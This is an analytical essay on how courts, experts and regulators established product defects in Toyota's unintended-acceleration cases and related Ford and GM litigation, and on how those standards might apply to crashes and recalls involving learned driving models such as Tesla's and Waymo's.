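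NASA ran a commercial tool called Coverity over Toyota's code and got 0.74 warnings per thousand lines. NASA's engineers wrote that a figure near or below one generally indicates a well-managed development process, and when they inspected the warnings from their tools, they found nothing that led to unintended acceleration. These results are evidence in Toyota's favour, but only about the kinds of mistake such tools check for. A tool that checks for suspicious lines will not detect that the watchdog timer is reset from the wrong signal, because every line involved can be good C.

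Toyota told NASA that its coding rules were older than MISRA C and that it followed about half of the MISRA rules anyway. Barr found only 11 MISRA rules in Toyota's coding standard, and the program broke five of those.

Toyota's age argument is a fair answer to the MISRA count, but it doesn't excuse violations of Toyota's own coding rules. Barr found that the program violated at least 32% of them. For instance, a "switch" in C picks an action according to a value, such as one action for 1 and another for 2. Toyota's rules required a default action for any other value. NASA counted 343 switches, at least 105 of which had no default. Other violations were trivial, including 58 variable names longer than 31 characters. A company can hardly call its own rules unreasonable, so breaking them is strong evidence of poor discipline, but it is weak evidence of danger until someone shows which rule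 was broken and where.

### Complexity scores and shared variables

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a function branches. If every decision is yes-or-no, the score is the number of decisions plus one. A function with ten such decisions in a row scores 11 and has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes through it. A function that scores 50 can have as many as 2⁴⁹ routes, more than 500 trillion, though in real programs many of them can never occur.

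Koopman testified that scores of 15 or 20 are "not so bad", that engineers consider anything over 50 untestable, and that above 75 every change will probably create a bug. Toyota's program had 67 functions above 50, and the one that calculates the throttle angle scored 146. Koopman (2014) adds in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that this function was 1,300 lines long and had no unit test plan (a plan for testing it by itself).

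Calling the throttle function "untestable" is too strong. Nobody can try every route through it, but 146 well-chosen tests would usually be enough to take every branch at least once, which is tedious but possible. The thresholds come from a US Air Force reliability centre's summary of common opinion in the industry. A function that only picks from a menu of 60 simple cases would also score about 60, yet it would be easy to test. The score helps a reviewer decide where to look first. The throttle function's missing test plan is more damaging than its score, because that criticism doesn't depend on anyone's threshold.

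The program also had more than 11,000 global variables, one of which held the throttle command. Data can be lost when two tasks use the same variable at the same time. For example, one task reads a value of 20, the other changes it to 0, and the first then writes back 21, overwriting the 0. Programmers can prevent this by briefly blocking interruptions, but NASA found that Toyota's programmers did not always do so. NASA's engineers estimated that checking every shared variable by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said it had done this and kept an annotated list. NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample, which supports Toyota's claim but does not prove it. Even if every check was right, somebody would have to repeat many of them whenever the program changed. The part of the program that learns the pedal's resting position used 1,255 global variables by itself.

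### How Toyota checked its work

Koopman's broader complaint was about the development process. In addition to MISRA C, there are MISRA guidelines from the mid-1990s on how to develop safe software for cars. Under these, engineers first rate how bad a failure could be, from 0 to 4, and then do the amount of checking required at that level. Koopman put the throttle system at level 3, where a failure could plausibly kill a few people.

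At that level, the guidelines call for specifications in mathematical notation, controlled records of tools and versions, and documented review and testing. Koopman testified that Toyota had informal specifications and reviewed only some modules. A 2007 company document listed several checking steps, including module inspections, as "no knowledge at Toyota".

The most persuasive criticism was about peer review, in which someone other than the author reads the code. Koopman said that peer review finds half to two-thirds of defects, and he could find no written record of it at Toyota. Records matter because they show whether reviews work. If reviewers read 10,000 lines and report no problems, they are probably not reading carefully, but a manager without records wouldn't know that.

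He also used a fault tree to criticise Toyota's failure analysis. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes below. An "or" joins faults when any one of them is enough, and an "and" joins faults that must happen together. A safe design needs at least one "and" on every path to the top. The Camry's pedal sent two signals so that the computer could compare them. But this did not create a real "and", because both signals passed through the same converter on the same chip, and one fault there could corrupt both.

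Toyota's lawyers answered some of this well. They read out NASA's finding that the system had multiple independent safety features to guard against single failures and some double failures. Koopman agreed that NASA never used the phrase "single point of failure", which he had read into its description of the design. He had not tested a converter failure himself, and he did not claim that any defect had caused Bookout's crash. The converter is therefore a weaker example than Task X, which engineers had stopped in a real car.

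Koopman's argument about testing was stronger. He credited Toyota with about 12 million hours of testing. If 400,000 Camrys from one model year each run for an hour a day, they accumulate 146 million hours in a year. A fault that occurs once in 20 million hours could easily escape the testing and then appear in those cars about seven times a year. No manufacturer can afford enough test driving to reliably find such rare faults, which is why the guidelines emphasize design and review so heavily.

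### Do broken rules predict faults?

The plaintiffs estimated the number of bugs from the number of rule violations, using data published by a Toyota engineer, Mr. Kawana. His data suggested one major bug and three minor ones for every 30 violations. Koopman divided the 81,514 violations by 30 for the jury and got 2,717 major bugs. He said this was not an exact count, but that the real number was not as low as ten.

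The calculation is not very reliable. Koopman acknowledges in later slides that the data came from infotainment software, which runs features such as the radio and navigation. The result also depends on who counts the violations. Using NASA's count of 7,134 would give 238 major bugs in the same program, less than a tenth as many.

Independent research gives the formula little support. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), by Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen, compared MISRA C violations with the faults that developers later fixed in an industrial embedded program. The program broke 72 rules, but violations of only a small minority of them predicted faulty lines better than chance. Overall, a higher number of violations was not associated with more faults. Boogerd and Moonen warned that enforcing the whole standard could make software less reliable, because every edit made to satisfy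 a rule can introduce a new fault. The following year, they studied a larger program and again found few useful predictors, only ten rules.

These studies covered only two programs, and they counted known faults, so they could not measure rare ones that nobody had found. Rare faults are the ones that matter in a throttle. Still, an expert who claims that many violations imply many dangerous bugs now has to explain these results. Showing what one particular violation could do is a much safer argument.

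### Voluntary rules in a courtroom

No law required Toyota to follow MISRA C or the longer guidelines, but plaintiffs could still use them against the company. In a negligence claim, a published standard is evidence that the industry knew about the danger and had an affordable way to reduce it. In a design defect case, the standard can also help show that a safer alternative existed.

Koopman said that Toyota did not have to use MISRA, only something "just as good", and that a company with a private standard should be able to show that it is as good as the public ones. That is a sensible demand from an engineer, but the legal burden of proof stayed with the plaintiffs. Toyota's lawyer also asked whether any other car of the 2005 model year had the separate converters that Koopman considered essential, and Koopman didn't know. Jurors might reasonably wonder how accepted a practice is if the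 witness can't name one competitor that follows it. But the answer would not have settled the case, because American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, although most tugs had none.

Compliance helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Chizek's *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, which is sceptical of the plaintiffs' case, explains that breaking a mandatory safety regulation is automatically negligent in most American jurisdictions, while meeting a regulation or an industry standard is usually only evidence of reasonable care. A plaintiff can always argue that a careful company would have done more. But compliance makes it harder to portray the company as reckless, which matters for punitive damages.

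Chizek also argues that documented compliance with MISRA C and with AUTOSAR, a shared software design for cars, would probably have rebutted most of the theory about flipped bits and corrupted memory. This seems to overrate MISRA C, which governs how people write C. A program could follow every MISRA C rule and still keep only one copy of the operating system's task bits. AUTOSAR does deal with memory protection, but the group behind it formed in 2003, too late to have much influence on a 2005 car. Chizek is more convincing when he advises carmakers to write down their safety reasoning before selling a product and have managers sign it, whereas many companies prefer to purge their files.

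### What replaces coding rules for a learned model?

The car that missed the stopped truck could pass a MISRA C review because the rules apply to its ordinary code, which worked, and not to the weights that gave the truck too low a score. Four newer standards come closer to addressing this problem, in different ways.

Under ISO 26262, first published in 2011, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The ratings set a level from A to D, and levels closer to D require stricter design, review and testing. An expert could check whether the carmaker rated the hazard of failing to detect a truck too low, or skipped work that the level required. But the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and every component in this car worked as its designers had specified.

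ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that doesn't work well when the sun is low. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test them and try to reduce the number they haven't discovered yet. An expert would ask whether the engineers had listed "stopped truck at dusk" among these conditions. If they had, the company knew of the danger and should have test results. If they hadn't, the expert would ask whether a reasonable search would have found it.

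UL 4600, a 2020 standard whose development Koopman led, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not cover this car, whose driver was in charge. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its car will detect stopped vehicles because it has two sensors, and support the claim with tests in which the camera and the radar each missed one vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same vehicle once in a million times. An expert would challenge the assumption of independence, as Koopman did for the two pedal signals. If some shared cause defeats both sensors once in 10,000 times, the car will miss stopped vehicles about a hundred times as often as the company claimed.

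ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI components in road vehicles directly. It extends the safety argument to the training data, the model and its performance after release. An expert could ask what the company required of its data, how many pictures of trucks at dusk it contained, and whether anyone looked into misses reported from the road. (Testing the model itself after a crash is a separate job.)

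None of these documents provides a simple count of violations, which is probably an improvement. An expert has to find the weak step in the company's reasoning and connect it to the crash, as the best parts of the Toyota testimony did. This works only if the company wrote its reasoning down, and Koopman noted in his slides that NASA had disclosed no written safety argument from Toyota. Writing a safety case also exposes the company to legal risk, because the company normally acknowledges in it that some danger remains. A plaintiff's lawyer can read that admission to a jury, as happened with Ford's cost figures in the Pinto case.

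Court decisions that rest on any of these four standards are hard to find. The Bookout judge did have to decide whether to admit ISO 26262, and her caution suggests how other judges may treat the newer standards. When Koopman mentioned ISO 26262, Toyota objected that the standard had not taken effect until 2011, six years after the car's model year. The plaintiffs answered that drafts existed in 2005 and that Toyota had sat on the committee. The judge would not admit the standard until she saw proof that Toyota had known of the drafts. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they had a document from 2005, but it was in Japanese, and they moved on. Anyone who wants to hold a car designed in 2022 to ISO/PAS 8800 will face the same objection and will need to find out who from the company sat on the committee that wrote it.

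## What did courts require when no specific fault could be found?

On 7 October 2013, the federal judge in charge of the consolidated Toyota cases ruled that a jury could hold Toyota liable for a crash even though none of the plaintiff's experts could name the fault that caused it (Selna, 2013, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*). In the same order, he barred those experts from telling the jury that software had caused the crash. He explained his reasons at length, unlike the Oklahoma jurors who found against Toyota on 24 October in a different lawsuit about the same model of car and gave no reasons.

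### A car that started from rest

Ida St. John was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Columbus, Georgia, in April 2009 (Fisk and Callahan, 2013, *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out*). She had stopped at a stop sign in front of a school and was about to turn right. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild" and kept speeding up while she tried to brake. It crossed the school grounds, hit a sign and a pine tree, and ran into a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She gave sworn testimony twice before she died in 2012, and her grandson continued the case for her estate.

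Toyota asked for summary judgment. The plaintiff could not identify a defect that had opened the throttle, had no physical trace of one and could not prove that the car's fail-safes had failed. Toyota argued that the only reasonable conclusion was that St. John had pressed the wrong pedal.

St. John's case was harder than Bookout's in one respect. When Task X stops running, the throttle only freezes where it is. Bookout's car was already moving, but St. John's was standing still with the throttle open only about 6.5 degrees, enough to keep the engine idling. Freezing it there would not have sent the car across a school yard, so something had to open it further first.

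### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under the malfunction doctrine, which long predates software in cars, a jury may infer that a product was defective from the way it failed, without proof of what was wrong inside it. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third), the usual statement of the rule, sets two conditions. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect, and a defect that existed when the product was sold must have at least contributed to it. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of an airliner that fails catastrophically, where the plaintiff need not show whether a fuel tank exploded or an engine broke if the inference is otherwise fair.

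Georgia courts had accepted this kind of circumstantial evidence for manufacturing defects. In a 1978 case, a tyre blowout destroyed the part that would have contained the defect. The court refused to let a manufacturer escape liability just because its defect had destroyed itself. In a later case, a maintenance worker had thrown away the fire extinguisher that exploded, and the injured person could still go ahead with the claim.

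Selna found no published Georgia decision that extended this reasoning to design defects, and a software fault is usually a design defect. When a federal judge hears a state-law claim and the state's highest court has not decided the point, the judge must predict how that court would rule. Selna predicted that Georgia's Supreme Court would allow circumstantial evidence here too, and would not require the plaintiff "to trace the untraceable". The Camry's software had never recorded any evidence of a fault, which left the plaintiff with the same difficulty as the destruction of evidence in the tyre case.

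This is a sensible extension of the tyre case, but it was only a forecast, and it does not bind other courts. A federal court in Georgia had ruled the other way in 2012, in a case about a Ford that caught fire in its owner's garage. It required expert testimony both that the car had a defect and that the defect had caused the fire. Selna acknowledged that following this decision would have ended St. John's case, but he was not obliged to follow it, and he thought it relied more on earlier federal decisions than on Georgia's own.

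He found some support in an example in the Restatement. A driver in a new car with 300 miles on it feels something crack below the steering column, and the car swerves into a wall. An expert finds four possible defects in the steering and can't say which one was responsible, yet the driver does not have to choose between them. St. John's case was similar in part, but her Camry was about four years old. The expert in the example also testifies that a steering defect caused the crash, while no expert would be allowed to say that a defect had caused hers.

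### What an empty record proves

The Camry's engine computer did not record software failures. Nigel Jones, one of the plaintiff's software experts, called this a deliberate design choice and complained that Toyota then treated the lack of proof as proof that nothing had failed. Toyota acknowledged in internal documents that such a failure would be hard to reproduce because it left no trace.

Selna wrote that if the software had kept track of its failures, an empty record would have supported Toyota. Because the software kept no such record, he considered the lack of evidence "merely inconclusive".

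Simple arithmetic shows why he was right. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the record, a software fault and a pedal error are equally likely. If the computer would have recorded 95% of software faults and the record is empty, the probability of a software fault drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. If the computer would have recorded none of them, the probability stays at 50%.

But a plaintiff whose claim is no more than 50% likely to be true still loses. Selna only stopped Toyota from using the absence of a log as evidence. He did not penalise Toyota for failing to log, and he did not presume a defect, as some newer statutes do. The plaintiff therefore needed other evidence, which was mainly St. John's testimony. A judge must assume such testimony is true when the other side asks for summary judgment. Witnesses at the scene had also heard her say repeatedly that the car would not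 stop.

### Why coding practice still counted

Georgia courts judge designs by the risk-utility test, so the plaintiff could use evidence about how Toyota had designed its software even if nobody could connect a particular mistake to the crash. Selna let experts testify that Toyota had failed to follow suitable coding standards and that its development process was poor. Toyota objected that one such standard, MISRA C, was voluntary. Selna answered that Toyota could raise this in cross-examination, and he left open whether MISRA C was an "industry standard" in the legal sense.

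The plaintiff also offered two safer designs: a pump that would maintain the vacuum that assists the brakes, even with the throttle open, and a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver brakes. Toyota already had an override that acted when the driver pressed both pedals, but it would not help if the throttle opened while nobody was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiff's experts proposed a version that compared the brake with the throttle itself. Selna admitted testimony about their version but excluded criticism of Toyota's, because a system that responded to both pedals being pressed was irrelevant to what St. John described.

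The failure-to-warn claim also survived. An internal Toyota email mentioned about 60,000 results from a keyword search for complaints about unintentional acceleration. In a tentative ruling a week earlier, Selna had described these as more than 60,000 complaints about unintended acceleration in Camrys. In the final ruling, he called them search results and added that the email's author thought most of the complaints probably concerned a different problem. He still considered the repeated complaints enough for a jury to find that Toyota should have warned owners.

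### Ruling out the driver

Toyota's best legal argument came from Georgia cases in which the plaintiff lost even though a part had clearly failed. In one, a truck's brakes failed, but the cause could have been a defect, a careless repair or the heavy trailer it was pulling. In another, the air bags did not inflate in a car that had been driven 50,000 miles in three years, and the plaintiffs had no expert to rule out causes other than a defect. A federal court in Georgia rejected a similar air-bag claim against Toyota in 2008, reasoning that a mechanical system's failure is not in itself evidence that the maker sold it with a defect. St. John's experts could not rule out pedal error, so Toyota argued that her estate should lose too.

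Selna distinguished these cases because everyone in them agreed that the brakes or air bags had failed and disputed only why. In St. John's case, the parties disputed whether anything in the car had failed. If jurors believed that her foot was not on the accelerator, they would have found a malfunction and also ruled out the one competing explanation. They didn't need an expert to decide that, and Toyota had persuaded Selna to keep expert opinions about her foot out of the trial. He suggested asking the jurors on the verdict form whether she had pressed the accelerator.

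The second step of this reasoning needs more support, because a malfunction in a four-year-old car does not prove that the car was defective when Toyota sold it, which is the point of the air-bag cases. Two of the plaintiff's own experts thought that corrosion had made the throttle stick, and corrosion can develop in use. Selna's inference works much better for software, because a program does not wear out and, unless somebody has updated it, an old car still runs the program it left the factory with.

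### The bug that nobody tested

In May 2013 Carl Muckenhirn, another of the plaintiff's software experts, found the kind of bug the team needed. It could replace the calculated throttle angle with a stored value of 84 degrees, which is wide open. Low voltage was one of the triggers. Barr wrote that the failure could happen at any time, even from a full stop.

Barr's report on the bug was dated 1 August, more than three weeks after the deadline for questioning experts. In an order that month in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), Judge Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California struck out the report as too late. In October he barred every expert from mentioning the bug to the jury, because Muckenhirn had testified that it could be tested and nobody had tested it. The plaintiff's lawyer protested that Muckenhirn had only meant that the fail-safe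 could be tested. Selna thought this was partly right, but noted that the question Muckenhirn answered had described triggering the bug and then seeing whether the fail-safe limited its effect. He suspected that the team had found the bug too late to try this test.

Muckenhirn could still tell the jury that corrupted memory has unpredictable effects, possibly including a throttle that opens from idle. He compared memory corruption to a shotgun blast that damages many places at once. Selna accepted that experts could not reproduce a random memory error or test millions of combinations of dead tasks, so he did not hold the lack of tests against them.

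Under this rule, an expert who finds a definite bug must test it, but an expert who says that corrupted memory could do almost anything does not have to test that claim. Scientifically, this is close to backwards, because the definite claim is the one a test could have disproved. In Selna's defence, the rule gives experts a strong reason to run any test they can. He also warned that failing to identify a specific bug weakened much of the plaintiff's evidence and left it open to attack in cross-examination.

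Selna put three limits on Barr's testimony:

- Barr could explain task death in general, including how it might happen and why its effects were unpredictable.
- He could not discuss the death of Task X in particular, because a frozen throttle did not fit a car that had been standing still.
- He could not say that software had caused the crash. Without the excluded bug, Selna considered the connection "too tenuous".

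Barr could also explain why the brake echo check might not have helped. He testified that St. John would have had to take all pressure off the brake for about a fifth of a second to trigger it. She had testified that she did take her foot off the brake. Selna reasoned that nobody had asked her about timing that fine, and nobody could ask her now, so a jury could infer that she had not released the pedal completely for that long. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the jury would have to believe her about which pedal she pressed but conclude that she had not quite lifted her foot when she said she had. A judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour at this stage, but jurors do not have to. Selna also relied on the possibility that a fault in the shared signal converter had fed the check old data.

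In Oklahoma that same month, jurors did hear Barr's opinion on causation. The facts explain part of the difference, because a frozen throttle was at least consistent with Bookout's crash. The rest comes from how much each judge let an expert say about causation. St. John's trial was due to start on 5 November, and Fisk and Callahan reported that it would be the first of the consolidated federal claims to reach a jury. Under Selna's order, jurors would have heard many ways the software could fail and then decided, without an expert's help, whether it had failed.

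### Two Fords, two results

Selna relied several times on *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company*, a New York case about a minivan in which Sotomayor (2002) wrote the appeals court's opinion. Kathleen Jarvis had owned her Ford Aerostar for six days. She testified that she started it with her right foot lightly on the brake, that it "took off", and that pumping the brake with both feet did not stop it. The minivan travelled about 330 feet and overturned in a ditch, leaving her with a serious head injury.

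Her expert, Samuel Sero, theorized that a loose ground connection and a second electrical fault had occurred together in the cruise control and opened the throttle. Moisture or heat could cause these faults, which could then disappear. Ford's expert agreed that the right combination of faults would open the throttle but had found no damage to the ground wire. Ford also pointed to a mechanical valve that should have shut off the cruise control as soon as she braked.

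The jury found Ford negligent and assigned 65% of the responsibility to the company and 35% to Jarvis. The trial judge threw out the verdict, writing that a plaintiff could not "define away the need to present proof" by choosing a theory in which the fault leaves no trace. No one had shown how often such a fault might occur, either.

The appeals court reinstated the verdict. Sotomayor explained that under New York law, a plaintiff does not have to prove a specific defect if the product did not perform as intended and the plaintiff has ruled out causes the maker is not responsible for. Jurors who believed Jarvis about where her feet were could reject Ford's claim that she had pressed the accelerator. Some physical evidence supported her account. When she sat in the van again, both her feet fit on the brake pedal, but on the accelerator she had to put one on top of the other. Five other Aerostar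 owners described similar incidents, and Ford had reports of sudden acceleration in 560 of the vans.

The trial judge's worry was serious. A theory that a fault occurred but left no evidence is very hard to refute, and hundreds of reports may show only that hundreds of drivers made the same mistake. But her remedy went too far, because it would have made the driver's own account almost worthless whenever a fault left no trace. Sotomayor set a more reasonable limit, under which Jarvis would have needed much more scientific evidence if rescuers had found her unconscious, with no memory of the crash and no witnesses.

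South Carolina's highest court was stricter with a similar claim. In *Watson v. Ford Motor Company* (Toal, 2010), it overturned an $18 million verdict for a driver left quadriplegic and the family of a passenger who died. Sonya Watson testified that her Ford Explorer sped up shortly after she set the cruise control, and that pumping the brakes did nothing. Her expert, the British electrical engineer Antony Anderson, blamed electromagnetic interference, meaning stray signals that disturb a circuit. He had never tested or published the theory, and he said that nobody could reproduce the malfunction in a test. He also could not say where the interference had come from or which part it had affected.

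The court held that the jury should not have heard Anderson's theory or the evidence of similar incidents that nobody had linked to interference. Watson had no case without that evidence, because, as Chief Justice Toal wrote, an accident or an alleged malfunction does not by itself make the manufacturer liable. Watson also had to prove that a better design was feasible, but Anderson had suggested twisting the wires in pairs without showing how this would work in a cruise control system.

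The trial judge in Watson's case thought the verdict could stand without expert testimony. He reasoned that a defect was the only explanation left, because Watson said her foot was not on the accelerator and other evidence suggested that the floor mat had not trapped the pedal. He cited the Restatement for this approach, known as the malfunction doctrine. One justice quoted his reasoning in a partial dissent and would have ordered a new trial. But there was also evidence against Watson on the floor mat. Her father had taken the Explorer to a dealer after two earlier incidents of sudden acceleration, and the technicians had found the mats upside down and the pedal catching on them.

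The two states had different rules, but the experts had also done different amounts of work. Sero had produced the acceleration on a working model of the cruise control's electrical parts, and Ford did not dispute that it could happen. The trial judge in Jarvis's case admitted that theory but excluded a second one, about stray electromagnetic signals, because Sero had not reproduced it. Anderson's whole theory was of that second kind. Demonstrating a fault on a bench seems to help a great deal in court, even though it does not prove what happened on the road.

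Success in one case does not guarantee success in the next. In *Nease v. Ford Motor Co* (2017), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that a jury should not have heard Sero's opinion about the speed control cable in a Ford pickup. The jury had awarded more than $3 million. In *Lance Belville v. Ford Motor Company* (Agee, 2019), the same court considered claims about electronic throttles in Fords built between 2002 and 2010, the nearest parallel to the Toyota litigation. It upheld the exclusion of all three of the plaintiffs' experts and summary judgment for Ford.

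### Real coding errors that lost

Unlike in St. John's case, the plaintiff's experts in a lawsuit about the Toyota Prius found mistakes in the code, but he still lost. Carney (2013) ruled on the case, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Hybrid Brake Marketing*, in the same California federal court and the same year as Selna.

The case concerned the anti-lock brakes, which briefly release pressure when a wheel seems about to lock. For the first few milliseconds, the system can't distinguish a bump from ice, so the brakes may ease off when they don't need to. Toyota chose to accept this because delaying the release would be dangerous on real ice. Once the system detects a bump, it is supposed to restore the pressure quickly.

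One expert compared the program with Toyota's specifications and found that Toyota had miscoded the instructions that let the rear wheels recognise a bump independently of the front wheels. Neither side disputed this. He later mentioned a second mistake, a check that measured pressure at the front wheels instead of the rear. Another expert drove a Prius over bumps and cracks 123 times and reported longer stopping distances in 77 runs.

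The expert who found errors in the code had not worked out how they affected the braking, and the expert who ran the braking tests had not examined whether those errors explained his results. The testing expert had also told his driver to keep constant pressure on the pedal, although most people press harder when a car does not slow down. When Toyota's experts let drivers brake naturally, the drivers stopped where they meant to. Judge Carney granted Toyota summary judgment. He reasoned that a departure from the specification is not a defect unless it affects how the car performs on the road.

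The comparison with St. John is imperfect because the Prius owner was suing under California consumer law and had never crashed. He had driven more than 40,000 miles over seven years and remembered one close call. Still, the two rulings are consistent. St. John's estate hadn't identified a fault but could go to trial because it had evidence of a malfunction. The Prius owner had no such evidence and could not, although he had identified faults. A plaintiff with a believable account of a malfunction may be better off than one who has found an error in the code.

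### The same rules applied to a learned model

The driver of the car that failed to brake for a stopped truck would benefit from not having to name a specific defect, since nobody can say which of several million weights was wrong. But the malfunction doctrine still requires a malfunction, which is harder to establish here than when a car accelerates with nobody on the pedal. The maker can argue that even a well-designed system working as intended will sometimes miss a stopped truck. If a court accepts that, the crash is not clearly of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the driver has to go back to the risk-utility test and argue for better training data or a second sensor.

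The driver may also be a poor witness. St. John and Jarvis could both describe what they did with their feet, but someone who trusted the car to brake may not have been watching the road. That person would be much like the driver in Sotomayor's example, who had no memory of the crash.

Selna's reason for excusing the lack of testing is probably weaker for a learned model. The experts in his case could not recreate a random memory error, but a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, should give nearly the same score every time it gets the same picture. An expert could show it 1,000 pictures of stopped trucks at dusk and count how many it misses. Nobody can try every possible picture, but the expert only needs ones that resemble the crash. If the model misses 300 of them, the jury has evidence of general causation and an estimate of how often the failure happens. Nobody could provide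 such an estimate for task death in the Camry. An expert who had access to the model but claimed, without running it, that it could not detect trucks at dusk could expect a court to treat that claim like Muckenhirn's claim about a bug.

The Prius ruling would also matter if an expert found thousands of wrongly labelled trucks in the training data. Those labels would be real errors, like the one in the rear-wheel code, but they would prove little until someone showed that they made the model miss trucks on the road.

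The argument from missing records is as strong as it was for the Camry. If the car saved its camera pictures, an expert can run the model on them and check whether it gives the truck a score of 0.3 again. If the car saved nothing, tests on similar pictures can show what the model tends to do, but not whether glare or mud had changed what the camera recorded that evening. On Selna's reasoning, the maker could not then use the lack of records as evidence that the system had worked. The maker would face no other consequence for keeping no records, so a company that expects its records to be embarrassing might prefer not to keep any.

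## How did regulators and prosecutors establish fault?

A company that keeps no records may face no consequences for that in a private lawsuit, but the US government has powers that an injured driver lacks. NHTSA can demand a company's data, count failures across a whole fleet and order a recall without showing that a defect caused any particular crash. Prosecutors can charge a company with lying about a danger even if no engineer can explain how the machine behaved. Fault is easier to establish this way, largely because regulators and prosecutors have easier questions to answer than a jury does in an injury case.

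### Wheels that broke

Federal law has required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects since 1966 and to repair them for free since 1974. The statute defines a defect circularly, as including any "defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the Wheels case, was the first appeals ruling that helped clarify the term.

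General Motors fitted a three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks of the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke apart on the road. The government gathered sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures. Its statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported one. GM had installed 810,000 of the wheels, so even 1,503 failures would be only about one in 540. GM blamed the owners, many of whom had loaded their trucks with heavy campers.

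The court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". "Significant" means only more than a trivial number, and it will not normally be a large percentage. It depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. (The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk, which nobody disputed about wheels that fall apart.)

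The government did not have to show why the wheels broke. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures is prima facie proof of a defect, so the government wins unless the maker rebuts that proof. For a part that wears out, such as a brake lining, the government must first show that the part failed before the age at which it is normally replaced.

The appeals court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had said that the cause of the failures was irrelevant. GM could still win by proving that the failures came from abuse or neglect that it could not have foreseen. Ordinary abuse was no excuse, because Congress wanted to protect careless owners too. GM's lawyer had also said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and the government pointed to a 1965 Chevrolet brochure that showed one of these trucks carrying a camper and towing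 a motorboat. GM got its trial because some owners had described very heavy loads, one of them a total of 9,700 pounds on a truck rated for 6,700 at most.

This test is far easier to meet than the one St. John's estate faced. Her estate had to connect a defect to one crash in Georgia, whereas the government only had to show that the wheels broke too often. The court explained that the rules for awarding damages don't control the statute, because its purpose is to prevent accidents. So a recall doesn't prove an injured person's case.

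### Skids that might have been normal

A broken wheel is plainly a failure, but in a later case against GM, the D.C. Circuit had to decide what happens when it is unclear whether there was a failure.

NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of compact models, locked too early under braking and sent the cars into a spin. Twelve drivers testified to this in court and 41 more in depositions, and NHTSA counted over 4,000 complaints. GM won after a 113-day trial, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the result on appeal in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988).

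Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery road, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. Even drivers who truthfully reported a skid had no way of knowing whether another car would have skidded too. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that NHTSA had to prove that "failures had occurred, not merely that consumers had complained".

The number of complaints didn't establish that the X-car was defective, partly because NHTSA had inflated it. In January 1983 the agency gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. NHTSA didn't tell the networks that it had instructed the test driver not to correct the skid. Over the next two weeks, GM and NHTSA received more complaints about skidding X-cars than in the previous three and a half years. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and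 528 other cars and found nothing unusual about the X-car's brakes.

The court left the Wheels rule in place. It said that NHTSA did not have to supply an engineering explanation, and that complaints alone might be enough in another case. But when the agency relies on circumstantial evidence to show that anything failed, the maker may respond with test results, and the judge may consider the lack of an explanation. In such a case, the agency must still persuade the court that a defect is more likely than not.

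This distinction makes unintended acceleration hard for a regulator to prove. The Toyota complaints also rose with publicity, driver error was a strong rival explanation, and NASA's engineers never reproduced a runaway. The court mentioned an even closer parallel, an investigation of Ford transmissions that drivers said had slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA said it had more than 23,000 reports but settled without a recall, because the driver's part in each incident made proof "difficult, if not insurmountable". GAO, Congress's audit office, found that NHTSA had closed one investigation because the agency lost a federal appeal, apparently the X-car case, and three more because they were similar.

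### Recalls of a behaviour

A carmaker that recalls a wheel can name the part. Companies that recall driving software mostly describe what the car does.

| Recall | What the car might do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2023 | Cross intersections unsafely, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane | Software update |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Stop for a school bus, then set off again while its lights are still flashing | Software update, already installed |
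| Waymo, spring 2026 | Slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road | Tighter weather limits and new maps; software update to follow |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving; software update to follow |

The Tesla recall covered about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. Waymo runs taxis with no driver and owns every car it recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the school bus recall, Waymo said it had designed its system to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which may be why cars that had stopped moved off again. In its letters acknowledging the standing-water and construction-zone recalls, NHTSA describes the defects simply as what the software may allow the vehicle to do. The construction-zone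 recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

Under the Wheels rule, a record of bad performance can establish a defect without an explanation of how the model's weights caused it. The rule suits driverless cars particularly well. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus breaks the law, a camera can record it, and the company has no driver to blame. The violation is therefore much more like a broken wheel than a skid, which could be the driver's fault.

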